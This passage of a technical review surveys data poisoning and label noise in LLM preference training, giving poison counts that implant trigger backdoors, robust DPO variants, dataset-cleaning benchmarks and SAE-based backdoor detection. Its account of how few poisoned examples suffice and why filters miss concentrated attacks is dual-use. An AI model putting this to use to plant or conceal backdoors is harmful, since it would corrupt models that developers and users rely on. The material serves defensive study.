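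The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. Model size and data grew together in the main comparison, so larger models' greater ability to learn from few examples could have hidden some of the effect of dilution. But Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text and got similar results.

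Their fine-tuning experiments separate the effect of dataset size from that of model size more clearly, because the model stays the same. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three cases, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern when they trained it to comply with harmful requests.

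Souly and colleagues looked for a formula that fits the GPT-3.5 results and found

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k),

where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, reaching 80% with 100,000 examples takes about 17% more poison than with 1,000. If it also held for the larger dataset in the earlier example, an attacker who needed 250 examples among 10,000 would need about 280 among a million, not 25,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit equally well, and they tested nothing above 100,000.

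The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs varies from case to case. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B with a backdoor that makes an agent secretly call a tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when they made up 49% of the data. The count again predicted success much better than the share, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) kept the number of poisoned examples fixed, and success on LLaMA-3-8B still ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples were used. A developer who tests only randomly chosen poisoned examples could therefore badly underestimate what a careful attacker can do.

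### Should the same hold for RLHF?

Only one of these studies poisoned preference labels, and it didn't vary the amount of clean data.

| Study | What was poisoned | Varied clean data with the poison count fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Preference pairs, for DPO and similar methods | No |
| Bowen and colleagues | Fine-tuning examples | No |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining text | No |
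| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining text and fine-tuning examples | Yes |
| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning examples | Yes, fourfold |
| *Pick Your Poison* | Fine-tuning examples | No |

Results from fine-tuning can overstate the danger to preference training. When Fu and colleagues moved their content injection attack from DPO to the earlier fine-tuning stage, the average increase in mentions of the target grew from 4 to 86 points for Phi-2 and from 43 to 95 for Llama-3-8B.

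As the experiments on user ratings suggested, clean data probably dilutes an attack only when it contradicts the poison. Souly and colleagues diluted their fine-tuning data with harmless instructions, which did not train the model to ignore the trigger. Clean preference data would also seldom contradict a rare trigger, so the number of poisoned pairs should matter most for the reward model. A label-flip attack without a trigger would have to grow with the dataset. In the vaccine example, a dataset 100 times larger with the same mix of subjects would contain 25,000 vaccine pairs instead of 250, and the attacker would need 100 times as many flips.

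In RLHF, the policy also has to be trained on prompts containing the trigger during PPO. Suppose a developer runs PPO on 30,000 prompts drawn at random from the preference data. If 250 of 10,000 prompts in that data contain the trigger, about 750 of the prompts drawn will contain it. If 250 of a million do, only seven or eight will. The share of prompts containing the trigger then matters even if the reward model has learned the backdoor perfectly. If the developer instead goes through the whole dataset once, the policy is trained on all 250 in both cases, though they are spread more thinly in the larger dataset.

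No published experiment seems to have kept the number of poisoned pairs fixed while enlarging the preference dataset and running RLHF at each size. The closest is *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, which used four models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters and varied only the share of poisoned pairs. In its tests of single attacks on the smallest model, flipping 2% of the pairs and adding a trigger succeeded completely with DPO, but flipping 5% for a reward model followed by PPO achieved almost nothing. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, 5% is about 2,100 pairs, far more than the 250 poisoned documents that worked in pretraining.

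Rando and Tramèr's backdoor survived PPO at 5% poisoning, but their policy had first been trained to imitate the poisoned winning answers, so their result need not conflict with this one. In *Sequential Data Poisoning*, too, the attack on PPO succeeded once the earlier fine-tuning data was also poisoned. Ninety poisoned examples in that data, 2% of those that taught the model to refuse harmful requests, produced a backdoor that clean PPO almost eliminated, but the backdoor survived when the reward model's data was poisoned as well.

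## Can the training objective be made to tolerate wrong labels?

A developer who can't tell which labels are wrong can still change the loss so that wrong ones do less harm. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 with their assumed 10% chance of a random answer. If m is the recorded winner's reward minus the loser's, their loss is

−log(0.05 + 0.9 σ(m)).

The 0.05 is the chance that the labeller answered at random and happened to pick this winner. Suppose the reward model favours one clip by 5 points and a label contradicts it. Under the ordinary loss, the gradient on the score gap has size 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. Under this loss it is 0.11, because the loss allows for the label being a random answer. If the gap is only 1 point, the gradient falls much less, from 0.73 to 0.61. The change therefore mainly reduces the effect of labels that strongly contradict the reward model's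 scores.

Christiano and colleagues also tried to stop the reward model from memorising individual labels. They trained several reward models on different random samples of the labels, averaged their scores, and adjusted the training so that each model's loss on unseen labels stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times its loss on the training labels.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing treats every label as partly a vote for the other answer. Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, applied it to DPO in 2023 and called the result conservative DPO. Write L(m) = −log σ(m) for the ordinary DPO loss, where m is now the gap between the β log(π/π₀) terms of the recorded winner and loser. With an assumed flip rate e, the smoothed loss is

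(1 − e) L(m) + e L(−m).

The ordinary loss keeps falling as m grows, so a model that memorises a pair can become ever more confident about it. The smoothed loss pushes towards the recorded winner with strength 1 − e − σ(m), which reaches zero at

m = ln((1 − e)/e).

With e = 0.2, this is a margin of 1.39, or 80% confidence. If the model becomes more confident than that, the loss pushes its confidence back down.

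Smoothing limits the damage from memorising a wrong label, but it doesn't undo the effect of flips on the whole dataset. On average, it has the same effect as flipping another share e of the labels. Suppose every judge prefers A and 20% of the labels are then flipped. Ordinary training fits a gap of 1.39. Smoothing with e = 0.2 lowers A's effective share of wins from 80% to 68%, which shrinks the gap further, to 0.75. The model still ranks the pair correctly.

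### Subtracting the expected errors

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived a loss that cancels uniform flips on average. They looked for a corrected loss C whose average over possible flips equals the loss on the clean label. A right label has margin m and a flipped one has margin −m, so C has to satisfy

(1 − e) C(m) + e C(−m) = L(m), and

(1 − e) C(−m) + e C(m) = L(−m).

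Multiplying the first equation by 1 − e and the second by e, then subtracting, removes C(−m) and leaves

C(m) = [(1 − e) L(m) − e L(−m)] / (1 − 2e).

Label smoothing adds a share of the opposite label's loss, whereas robust DPO subtracts it, then divides by 1 − 2e to restore the original scale, where e is the share of labels that are flipped. If e = 0.2 and the margin is 1 in favour of the better answer, the ordinary loss is 0.31 for a correct label and 1.31 for a flipped one. The corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. With 80% of labels correct and 20% flipped, the corrected losses average 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss for a correct label.

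The table compares how hard each loss pushes at this point. The last column is the average push towards the better answer when 20% of the labels are flipped. With clean labels and the ordinary loss, this average would be 0.27.

| Loss | Push from a right label | Push from a flipped label | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Christiano-style error term, e = 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
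| Label smoothing, e = 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| Robust DPO, e = 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.06 | 0.27 |

Only robust DPO restores the push that clean labels would give. It does this by strengthening the push from every label, including the flipped ones, so it depends on right labels outnumbering wrong ones on similar pairs. The push also never falls below e/(1 − 2e), which is 0.33 here, so if a model can memorise a pair separately from the others, robust DPO will keep widening the margin even when the label is wrong.

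The corrected loss also varies more. For one pair, its standard deviation is |m|√(e(1 − e))/(1 − 2e). With a margin of 1, this is 0.67 at a 20% flip rate, 2.4 at 40% and 5.0 at 45%, while the clean loss itself is 0.31. Chowdhury and colleagues note that omitting the division by 1 − 2e keeps the variance bounded and doesn't change which policy is best. But the useful part of the loss then shrinks as e approaches one half, so omitting the division doesn't make the labels more informative.

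Their theory shows the same cost. For log-linear policies, and if the starting model's answers cover the features well, the error of robust DPO is at most of order

√(d/n) / (1 − 2e),

where d is the number of weights and n the number of labels. Keeping the same guarantee as the flip rate rises takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, just as in the voting argument for random noise. In tests on film-review sentiment and the Anthropic data, robust DPO was more resistant to flipped labels than both ordinary and conservative DPO.

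### What if the flip rate is wrong?

Robust DPO assumes that the developer knows e and that every pair has the same flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing e by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. The consequences of a bad choice follow from the formula. If A wins a share p′ of the recorded comparisons, robust DPO fits the probability

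½ + (p′ − ½) / (1 − 2e).

Guessing too low a flip rate e is much safer than guessing too high. Suppose judges prefer A 90% of the time and 20% of labels are flipped, so p′ is 0.74. With e = 0.2, the formula recovers 0.9. With e = 0.1, it gives 0.8, and the fitted gap is 1.39 instead of 2.20. With e = 0.26, it gives 1, so the best gap is infinite, and only early stopping or some other limit on training keeps the fitted gap finite.

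A developer could easily overestimate the flip rate. *ROPO* (2024) cites many studies that found 20% to 40% noise in preference data, but it counts ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones. If 75 of 100 careful judges prefer A and nobody makes a mistake, a developer who assumes a 25% flip rate will train the model to treat A as the certain winner and the other 25 honest judgments as errors.

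Robust DPO can do worse than ordinary training when the flip rate is uneven. In the earlier example, 80% of the labels on tax questions were wrong, but only 10% of all labels were. If every judge would have agreed on the right answers, ordinary training gives those answers a 20% chance of winning. Robust DPO with e = 0.1 lowers this to 12.5%, because it strengthens the preference for whichever answer most labels favor.

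### Limiting or reweighting single pairs

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) needs no flip rate. It replaces the logistic loss with

(m − ½)²,

so each label asks for a margin of ½ and no more. If A wins a share p′ of the comparisons, the best margin is p′ − ½. Uniform flips then shrink every margin by the same factor, 1 − 2e, instead of shrinking the largest most. But the squared loss doesn't limit the push from a single label. A label that contradicts a margin of 1 pushes with strength 3, whereas in DPO no label can push harder than 1. The analysis by Im and Li of how accuracy declines with noise covers IPO as well as DPO, so a bounded target doesn't exempt a model from that decline.

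Another approach gives each pair its own error term. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) mentions a method by Bukharin and colleagues that adds noise to the difference between two rewards. A few large error terms are meant to account for labels that don't fit the rewards, while most terms stay at zero. If the loss adds a penalty of λ per unit of error, for example, no label can push the rewards harder than λ. With λ = 0.5 and the better response's reward higher by 1, a flipped label pushes with strength 0.5 instead of 0.73, while a correct label still pushes with strength 0.27.

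Distributionally robust methods train the model for the worst case among datasets that resemble the real one. Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), uses this theory to give each pair a single weight, meant to be lower for corrupted pairs. Kim and colleagues object that such methods also guard against changes in the prompts and answers, which developers can usually trust. Training for text the model will rarely see may make it too cautious.

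In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe ROPO as an adaptive form of label smoothing. It estimates the noise and adjusts the strength of the correction to match, so doubtful labels count for less.

DPO-PRO, the method Kim and colleagues propose, guards only against errors in the preferences. It starts from an estimate q of the probability that judges prefer A, and lets an imaginary opponent change q within a limit set by ρ. When the model favours A, the worst case is

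q − √(ρ q(1 − q)), or zero if that is negative.

With ρ = 0.1, an estimate of 0.70 becomes 0.56, and the fitted gap falls from 0.85 to 0.22. An estimate of 0.95 becomes 0.88, and the gap falls from 2.94 to 2.00. DPO-PRO therefore weakens preferences proportionally more when judges were divided. The calculation adds almost no compute to training.

But many datasets have only one vote per pair, which makes q either 0 or 1. The square root is then zero, and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. To differ from DPO, DPO-PRO needs several votes per pair, or an AI judge or reward model that gives probabilities. A developer could also smooth the labels first, but then every pair would be treated as equally uncertain.

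### Judging pairs during training

*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) introduces GAPO, which tests how fragile the model's preference on each pair is. For each batch, it temporarily moves the model's weights a short distance in the direction that most reduces the average margin. It then reduces the influence of the pairs whose margins fell furthest. GAPO doesn't estimate a flip rate or identify which labels are wrong.

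Cho and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on the Anthropic data with two kinds of flipped labels. Some flips were random, and others depended on length and made shorter answers win. The table shows the percentage of test pairs each model ranked correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

| Labels flipped | DPO, random | Dr. DPO, random | GAPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, by length |
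|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

With random flips, GAPO beat Dr. DPO by one point or less. Both were already about three points better than DPO on the original labels, and much of their lead over DPO at higher flip rates seems to come from that difference. With 40% of labels flipped, DPO had lost 6.3 points, GAPO 7.0 and Dr. DPO 7.4.

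The length-dependent flips are more revealing because these errors follow a rule that a model can learn. Dr. DPO did worse than guessing at flip rates of 20% and above. Perhaps so many wrong labels followed the same pattern that the right ones looked like outliers, and the reweighting favoured the errors. GAPO declined more gradually. Cho and colleagues say it remained the strongest method, though at 40% it only tied with DPO.

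A second test used Mistral-7B, with 20% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped at random. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of chatbot answers, GAPO won 27.8% of comparisons after a correction for length. Dr. DPO won 27.4%, and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting version, won 25.1%. With the original labels, GAPO had won 35.7% and SimPO 32.1%. GAPO did better than SimPO at both noise levels, but it was no less sensitive to noise, since the flips lowered its win rate by 7.9 points and SimPO's by 7.0.

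GAPO's protection is limited because it reduces the weight of flipped pairs only slightly. After one pass through data with 20% of labels flipped, flipped pairs had 16.9% less weight than clean ones on average, which is roughly equivalent to lowering the flip rate from 20% to 17%. Among the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, 30.1% were flipped, so most had correct labels. Cho and colleagues therefore warn against using the weights to identify bad labels.

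PORT, the method Zhu and colleagues propose, gives a weight to each token instead of each pair. Someone who wrongly says that Sydney is the capital of Australia may add that it is the largest city, which is true. A label on the whole answer can't separate the two statements. PORT compares the tokens at the same position in the winning and losing answers, and ranks their probabilities among all the tokens in the batch. The position's weight is

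1.5 · e^(−0.3(F_loser − F_winner)),

where each F is a rank from 0 to 1. A position counts for less when the model finds the loser's token unusually probable compared with the winner's.

The rank difference is a rough substitute for the weight in their theory, which falls as the chance of a flip or the size of the token's gradient rises. Neither is practical to measure for every token during training. In a sample of 8,752 tokens, the rank difference had a correlation of 0.45 with the product of gradient size and simulated noise, so it explained only about a fifth of the variation. The tokens being compared may also be unrelated, since two answers rarely make the same point at the same position.

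PORT nevertheless did well on the Anthropic data, where a GPT judge gave it a win rate of 68.5% at a 20% flip rate, 67.6% at 30% and 65.9% at 40%. Over the same range, DPO's win rate fell from 59.3% to 56.8% and then 53.4%, more than twice PORT's drop. When the noise level was 40% but errors fell mostly on close pairs, PORT's win rate was 62.5% and DPO's was 53.5%.

PORT's formula gives every token a weight of at least 1.11, so every token counts for more than it would in DPO with the same β. Comparing PORT with DPO at a higher β would show how much of the improvement comes from this overall increase and how much from giving different tokens different weights.

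### Which loss works best at 30% flips?

Zhu and colleagues also compared most of these losses on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions and preferences, with 30% of the labels flipped at random. The table shows win rates according to a GPT judge, averaged over three runs.

| Loss | LLaMA-2-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.8% | 46.3% |
| IPO | 57.4% | 46.7% |
| Conservative DPO | 60.5% | 46.9% |
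| Dr. DPO | 61.6% | 52.5% |
| Robust DPO | 62.1% | 50.4% |
| PORT | 67.6% | 53.6% |

Results typically varied by about one point between runs, so IPO's advantage over DPO could be chance. Smoothing helped LLaMA-2 but had almost no effect on Qwen3. Robust DPO did well on both models, as expected when labels are flipped uniformly, but it wasn't clearly better than Dr. DPO, which makes no assumption about the flip rate. SamS, which selects training examples instead of changing the loss, came second to PORT on LLaMA-2 and roughly tied with it on Qwen3.

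PORT's inventors ran all the rival methods themselves, using the same training conditions for each. But a method's inventors often know best how to tune it, so independent tests might find smaller differences.

### The cost when labels are clean

Protecting a model against wrong labels can make it learn less from correct ones. Kim and colleagues found that this effect was largest in a test based on a maternal health programme run by the non-profit ARMMAN, whose staff can phone only a limited number of women each week. Llama 3 8B had to turn an instruction, such as to prioritise young and low-income women, into a formula for deciding whom to call. An AI judge compared the resulting call plans with those from formulas in the training data.

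| Labels flipped | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% |
| 30% | 45.0% | 54.8% | 63.9% |

Without added noise, DPO beat Dr. DPO by 15 points and DPO-PRO by almost 20. With noise, the order reversed. In one example, a model trained with DPO on noisy labels answered a request to favour young and elderly women with a formula that also gave points for low income, while DPO-PRO left income out. DPO-PRO's caution helps when the training preferences contain accidental patterns, but it can also keep a model from learning real ones.

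It's unclear how large this drawback is, however. DPO-PRO's win rate rose by nearly 29 points when Kim and colleagues made its labels worse, and Dr. DPO's rose by nearly 15. Flipping labels shouldn't improve a model this much, so chance or some peculiarity of the task probably affected the results. The published win rates have no margins of error.

DPO-PRO's disadvantage was smaller in a more ordinary test on UltraFeedback. When no extra labels were flipped, GPT-4o-mini chose the DPO-trained model's answers over those in the dataset 43.8% of the time. DPO-PRO's win rate was 43.2% at its least cautious setting and 40.3% at its most cautious, the setting Kim and colleagues used in the health test. Dr. DPO did slightly better than DPO, at 44.9%.

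With 30% of the preferences flipped, the same judge still ranked DPO above DPO-PRO at every setting, and Dr. DPO above both. DPO-PRO came first only when 60% were flipped. A cautious method has an advantage there because it learns less from the labels, but when most labels are wrong, a developer would do better not to train on them at all.

GAPO performed well on the original labels, but each training step took about twice as long as with SimPO. When Cho and colleagues gave SimPO a second pass through the data to make up for the difference in training time, it reached 33.0% on AlpacaEval 2, still below GAPO's 35.7%.

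### Do these losses stop an attacker?

Robust DPO offers little protection against concentrated flips, for the same reason it fails on the tax questions. In the vaccine example, the attack left a fitted gap of −1.05. Robust DPO with e set to the correct overall flip rate, 0.005, changes the gap to −1.06. A developer who expected more errors and chose e = 0.1 would get −1.39. Trim-K is designed to defend against deliberate flips.

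Tests against the attacks described earlier gave similar results. In PoisonBench, robust DPO barely weakened the backdoor, as expected when most labels on examples containing the trigger are false, and IPO weakened it only somewhat more. ALIBI, which also corrects for label noise statistically, weakened the attack on Amazon reviews but had no significant effect on the one on LLaMA-7B.

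## Can bad labels be detected or kept out?

A developer can clean the data before training, by removing suspect pairs or flipping their labels, or collect labels in a way that lets fewer bad ones in. Changing the loss, by contrast, leaves every wrong label in the dataset.

### Thirteen ways to clean a dataset

The broadest comparison of cleaning methods is PrefCleanBench, a benchmark by Yeh and Li. It covers 13 methods, which find suspect pairs in three ways:

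- An AI judge, GPT-4o, scores both answers. A label is suspect if the losing answer gets the higher score (two methods).
- Reward models score the answers. Either eight models trained on the dataset itself produce an average reward gap, and the labels with the lowest gaps are suspect, or six public reward models vote on each label (six methods).
- Rules of thumb measure other signs of quality, such as how complex the prompt is or how much it helps a language model predict the answer (five methods).

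Yeh and Li cleaned four datasets with each method, trained Llama 3 8B on the cleaned data with DPO, and scored the trained models' answers with a reward model that was not used in the cleaning. The table shows average scores for some of the methods.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| AI judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
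| AI judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Majority of six models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Keep the most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Only one of the 13 cleaning methods, removing pairs by majority vote, raised the score on all four datasets. Cleaning raised the score in 22 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset and lowered it in the other 30, so a badly chosen method can be worse than not cleaning at all.

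Removing suspect pairs beat flipping their labels in 16 of 20 direct comparisons. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had marked as suspect. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products that the prompt gave no details about. Flipping a label can't fix a poor prompt, and some of the suspect labels were already correct.

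Yeh and Li attribute the majority vote's advantage over GPT-4o to pairs in which both answers are harmful. They argue that a single judge forced to choose would keep about half of these pairs, whereas a committee would split and be more likely to remove them. This explanation doesn't quite fit their rule, which removes a pair only when at least four of the six reward models oppose its label. If the models voted at random, that would happen only 34% of the time, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than the single judge. The quality of the six models may matter more than their number.

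Majority-vote removal also helped with other training methods, raising the average score in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training method. These included all four combinations with robust DPO, so cleaning helped even when the loss was designed for wrong labels. With four other base models, it helped in 11 of 16 cases.

The reward model that graded the results may have the same biases as the six that chose the data, which makes these scores less reliable. Majority-vote removal also did better when GPT-4o judged the results, but Yeh and Li counted ties as successes, so two equally good models could both score above 50%. Without verified labels, they also couldn't measure how many errors each method found or how many correct labels it discarded.

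### Reward models that disagree with their own training data

The reward-gap method dates from January 2024, when Wang, Zheng and colleagues published *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, with the pairs in a different order each time. For about 25% of the pairs, the average gap was negative, meaning that the models scored the losing answer higher even though they had trained on the label.

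As a check, they sorted the validation pairs by average gap and used GPT-4 to label them. GPT-4's labels matched the originals on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Reward models trained only on the lowest fifth of the training data did worse than guessing, and they improved when those labels were flipped.

In PrefCleanBench, however, flipping labels by this method lowered the score on HH-RLHF from 6.00 to 5.25, while removing the pairs raised it to 6.33. Both results can be right, because reversing a set of mostly wrong labels makes it informative, but doing so in a full dataset also makes some correct labels wrong. Judging by GPT-4's verdicts, about 16% of the labels in even the most suspect group would be wrong after flipping. For pairs with gaps near zero, Wang, Zheng and colleagues recommend label smoothing,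 since neither answer is clearly better.

### Leaving out the labels that fit worst

SelectiveRM, the method Pan and colleagues propose, filters labels while the reward model trains. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of matching two sets of things at the lowest total cost. Each update has five steps:

1. A frozen language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers z, with similar texts close together.
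2. The reward model predicts a score r̂ for each answer.
3. The algorithm calculates the cost of matching every recorded label r with every predicted score: C(i, j) = ‖z(i) − z(j)‖² + ℓ(r(i), r̂(j)), where ℓ is the training loss.
4. It finds the cheapest matching that covers only a share κ of the labels and leaves the rest unmatched.
5. The reward model trains on the matched labels.

Suppose a batch contains three nearly identical answers and one unrelated answer. The reward model gives the three similar answers a 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 chance of being good, but the third is labelled "bad". The model's own prediction for that answer gives the label a loss of −ln 0.2 = 1.61, and its neighbours' predictions give no lower loss. The unrelated answer has a low score that would fit the label, but it is too far away to count as a neighbour. If the other labels each have a loss of about 0.1 or 0.2, and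 κ is 0.75, the algorithm leaves out the third answer.

Pan and colleagues set κ to 1 minus the error rate that Cleanlab estimates, so for some datasets the method relies on a doubtful estimate. For SHP, the method would discard almost half the data.

In the main test, Pan and colleagues divided the ratings in three datasets into good and bad, then flipped 20% of the training labels. They measured the squared error of the predictions on unaltered test labels. The closest competing method was ILDE, which replaces each label with an estimated probability for each class.

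| Dataset | Ordinary training | ILDE | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM made clearly smaller errors than ordinary training but was only slightly ahead of ILDE, and ILDE had a lower average absolute error on HelpSteer. Most of SelectiveRM's improvement came from leaving labels out. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the error was 0.072 when the algorithm had to match every label, 0.062 when it could leave some out, and 0.057 when it also took similarity between texts into account.

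The better reward models made policies somewhat safer. After 20 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B gave safe answers to 74.5% of the attack prompts in HarmBench, a safety test, compared with 72.7% when its reward model was trained the ordinary way. With about 2,000 prompts, a difference this small could be due to chance. On a harder set of prompts meant to produce toxic text, the share of safe answers rose from 21.7% to 26.8%.

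### Why a filter for noise can miss an attack

These filters rely on wrong labels looking out of place among similar examples, but attackers can make wrong labels the majority. In the vaccine example, the attack left 185 labels favouring the worse answer and 65 favouring the better one. A reward model trained on this data scores the worse answer higher, so a filter that drops labels that disagree with the model's scores would remove the 65 correct ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM may fail when malicious labels imitate the regular patterns of clean data.

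Reward models trained elsewhere wouldn't inherit the poison this way. Suppose six outside models are each right on 75% of vaccine pairs and their mistakes are independent. Removing every label that at least four of them oppose would leave about 31 labels for the worse answer and 63 for the better one, which would restore the right preference. In practice, reward models often make the same mistakes, and several may have trained on the same public dataset. If that dataset is poisoned, the vote offers much less protection.

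Wang and colleagues tested a simple filter against RankPoison, their attack on answer length, by dropping the 5% of training examples with the highest loss and retraining. This weakened the attack but increased the share of harmful answers. RankPoison flips labels on pairs with similar scores, so the flipped labels don't have especially high losses. A flipped label on a pair whose scores differ by 0.2 has a loss of 0.80, while an honest label that contradicts a score gap of 2 has a loss of 2.13. The filter therefore probably removed some correct labels that the safety training needed.

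Outside judges could also miss poisoned pairs in which the winning answer is well written. Baumgärtner and colleagues consider their poisoned pairs hard to detect because the pairs closely resemble the original data. An answer that praises Coca-Cola can be better than the losing answer in every other respect, so the label looks correct on its own. The problem is visible only across many pairs, when the same brand appears repeatedly in winning answers. A search for names or phrases that are unusually common in winning answers might find this pattern, but an attacker could vary the wording.

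The strict quality filter weakened the PoisonBench attack on helpfulness, but it selected pairs for instruction-following, which is close to helpfulness. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker wants can't choose a filtering criterion so well.

### Looking for backdoors inside the reward model

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that converts a model's internal activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and can approximately reconstruct the activations from that list. Each number, or feature, tends to represent one recognisable pattern, which makes it easier to find which patterns an unusual input activates.

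*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses this technique to detect inputs that reverse a reward model's preference without changing which answer is better. One of the four models tested was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from Rando and Tramèr's backdoor experiments, trained on data that was 10% poisoned. Adding the trigger reversed 92.5% of its preferences on safety pairs it had ranked correctly.

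The researchers trained a small classifier to distinguish triggered pairs from ordinary ones. It was right 92.7% of the time when it used the autoencoder's features, but only 54.3% with the raw activations. They found the 200 features that the perturbed inputs had raised most and suppressed them whenever the reward model scored an answer. This restored the right preference on 95.1% of the triggered pairs and preserved it on 95.6% of the ordinary ones. Suppressing 200 random features restored the right preference on only 14.1% of the triggered pairs.

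A second method learns a correction to each score from all the features. It restored 91.5% of preferences on a test of factual answers but only 21.3% on the safety pairs. It worked better against misleading phrases added to the answers than against the backdoor.

The main limitation is that the researchers already knew the trigger and used it to train the classifier and choose the features. They didn't test an unknown trigger, and a developer who knew the trigger could search the training data for it. On another reward model, the researchers tested whether detection carried over to new misleading phrases and to paraphrases written by a different language model. Accuracy fell from 93.9% to 83.1% for the phrases and from 94.6% to 72.5% for the paraphrases.

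False alarms would also be common if triggers were rare. If one pair in 1,000 contained a trigger and the classifier was wrong equally often on pairs with and without one, it would raise about 80 false alarms for each trigger it caught. Suppressing the features avoids having to classify each input but leaves the poisoned labels in the dataset, where they could corrupt the next reward model.

*SAFER* (2025) uses safety-related features from sparse autoencoders to identify influential or problematic preference pairs, which a developer can then correct or remove. An attacker can use the same analysis, and *SAFER* includes a poisoning strategy based on it.

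### Safeguards when collecting labels

Collecting several labels per pair, as in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, can expose errors that would go unnoticed with a single label. If each annotator independently mislabels 20% of pairs, taking the majority of three labels roughly halves the error rate, and taking the majority of five cuts it to about 6%, but labelling costs three and five times as much.

Voting also limits the damage a small group of saboteurs can do. Suppose 5% of annotators always choose the worse answer and the rest never make mistakes. If each pair goes to one randomly assigned annotator, 5% of labels are wrong, but a majority vote of three reduces that to 0.7%. This protection disappears on specialist subjects if saboteurs make up most of the qualified annotators. For the same budget, the developer gets only a third as many labeled pairs, which may leave the reward model with less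 varied training data.

Checks with known answers are common in crowdwork. The developer mixes in pairs whose right answer is clear and sees which labellers get them wrong. Someone who clicks at random has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten checks in a row. If 5% of the pairs are checks, they take up about 5% of the labelling budget, and experts also have to spend time preparing them.

These checks are much weaker against an annotator who flips labels on only one subject, such as the vaccine, and answers checks on everything else honestly. If 50 checks have the same mix of subjects as the vaccine dataset, there is a 73% chance that none of them concerns the vaccine. More checks on sensitive subjects would help, but the developer has to guess which subjects an attacker will choose. Strict checks can also remove people with unusual but honest opinions, as Ghafouri and colleagues may have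 done when they dropped the least consistent annotators.

Separate roles, limits on contributors and records of where labels came from are best seen as proposed defenses against preference poisoning. Simple calculations suggest how they might help, but can't replace experiments.

If different people write the prompts and rank the answers, no one person can both plant a trigger and supply the false label. Suppose 5% of the people in each role are working together on an attack and the developer assigns prompts at random. Honest annotators would label 95% of the prompts that contain the trigger, so the reward model would be unlikely to learn to associate the trigger with harmful answers. Splitting the roles takes more coordination and can lower the quality of honest labels, because the person who asked a question often knows best what they wanted.

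A limit on each contributor's labels is most useful when it applies to each subject as well as to the total. In the vaccine example, an annotator who wrote their own prompts could produce a tie by adding 200 false pairs. With a limit of ten vaccine pairs per person, the attack would take 20 people or accounts. But a limit can exclude a specialist whose labels are better than anyone else's, and an attacker can get around it with fake accounts. The developer also has to know which labels came from the same person, so any limit on users' ratings has to be applied before their IDs are removed.

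Provenance records show who supplied each label, when, under which instructions, and who changed it later. They wouldn't prevent false labels, but a developer who discovered a malicious annotator could use the records to find that person's labels and retrain without them. A cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset could reveal later changes to the stored files. It wouldn't reveal labels that were false when they arrived, or swaps that a malicious training platform makes in its own copy. Storing the records costs little, but retraining a large model may be expensive.

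### Removing the reason to misreport

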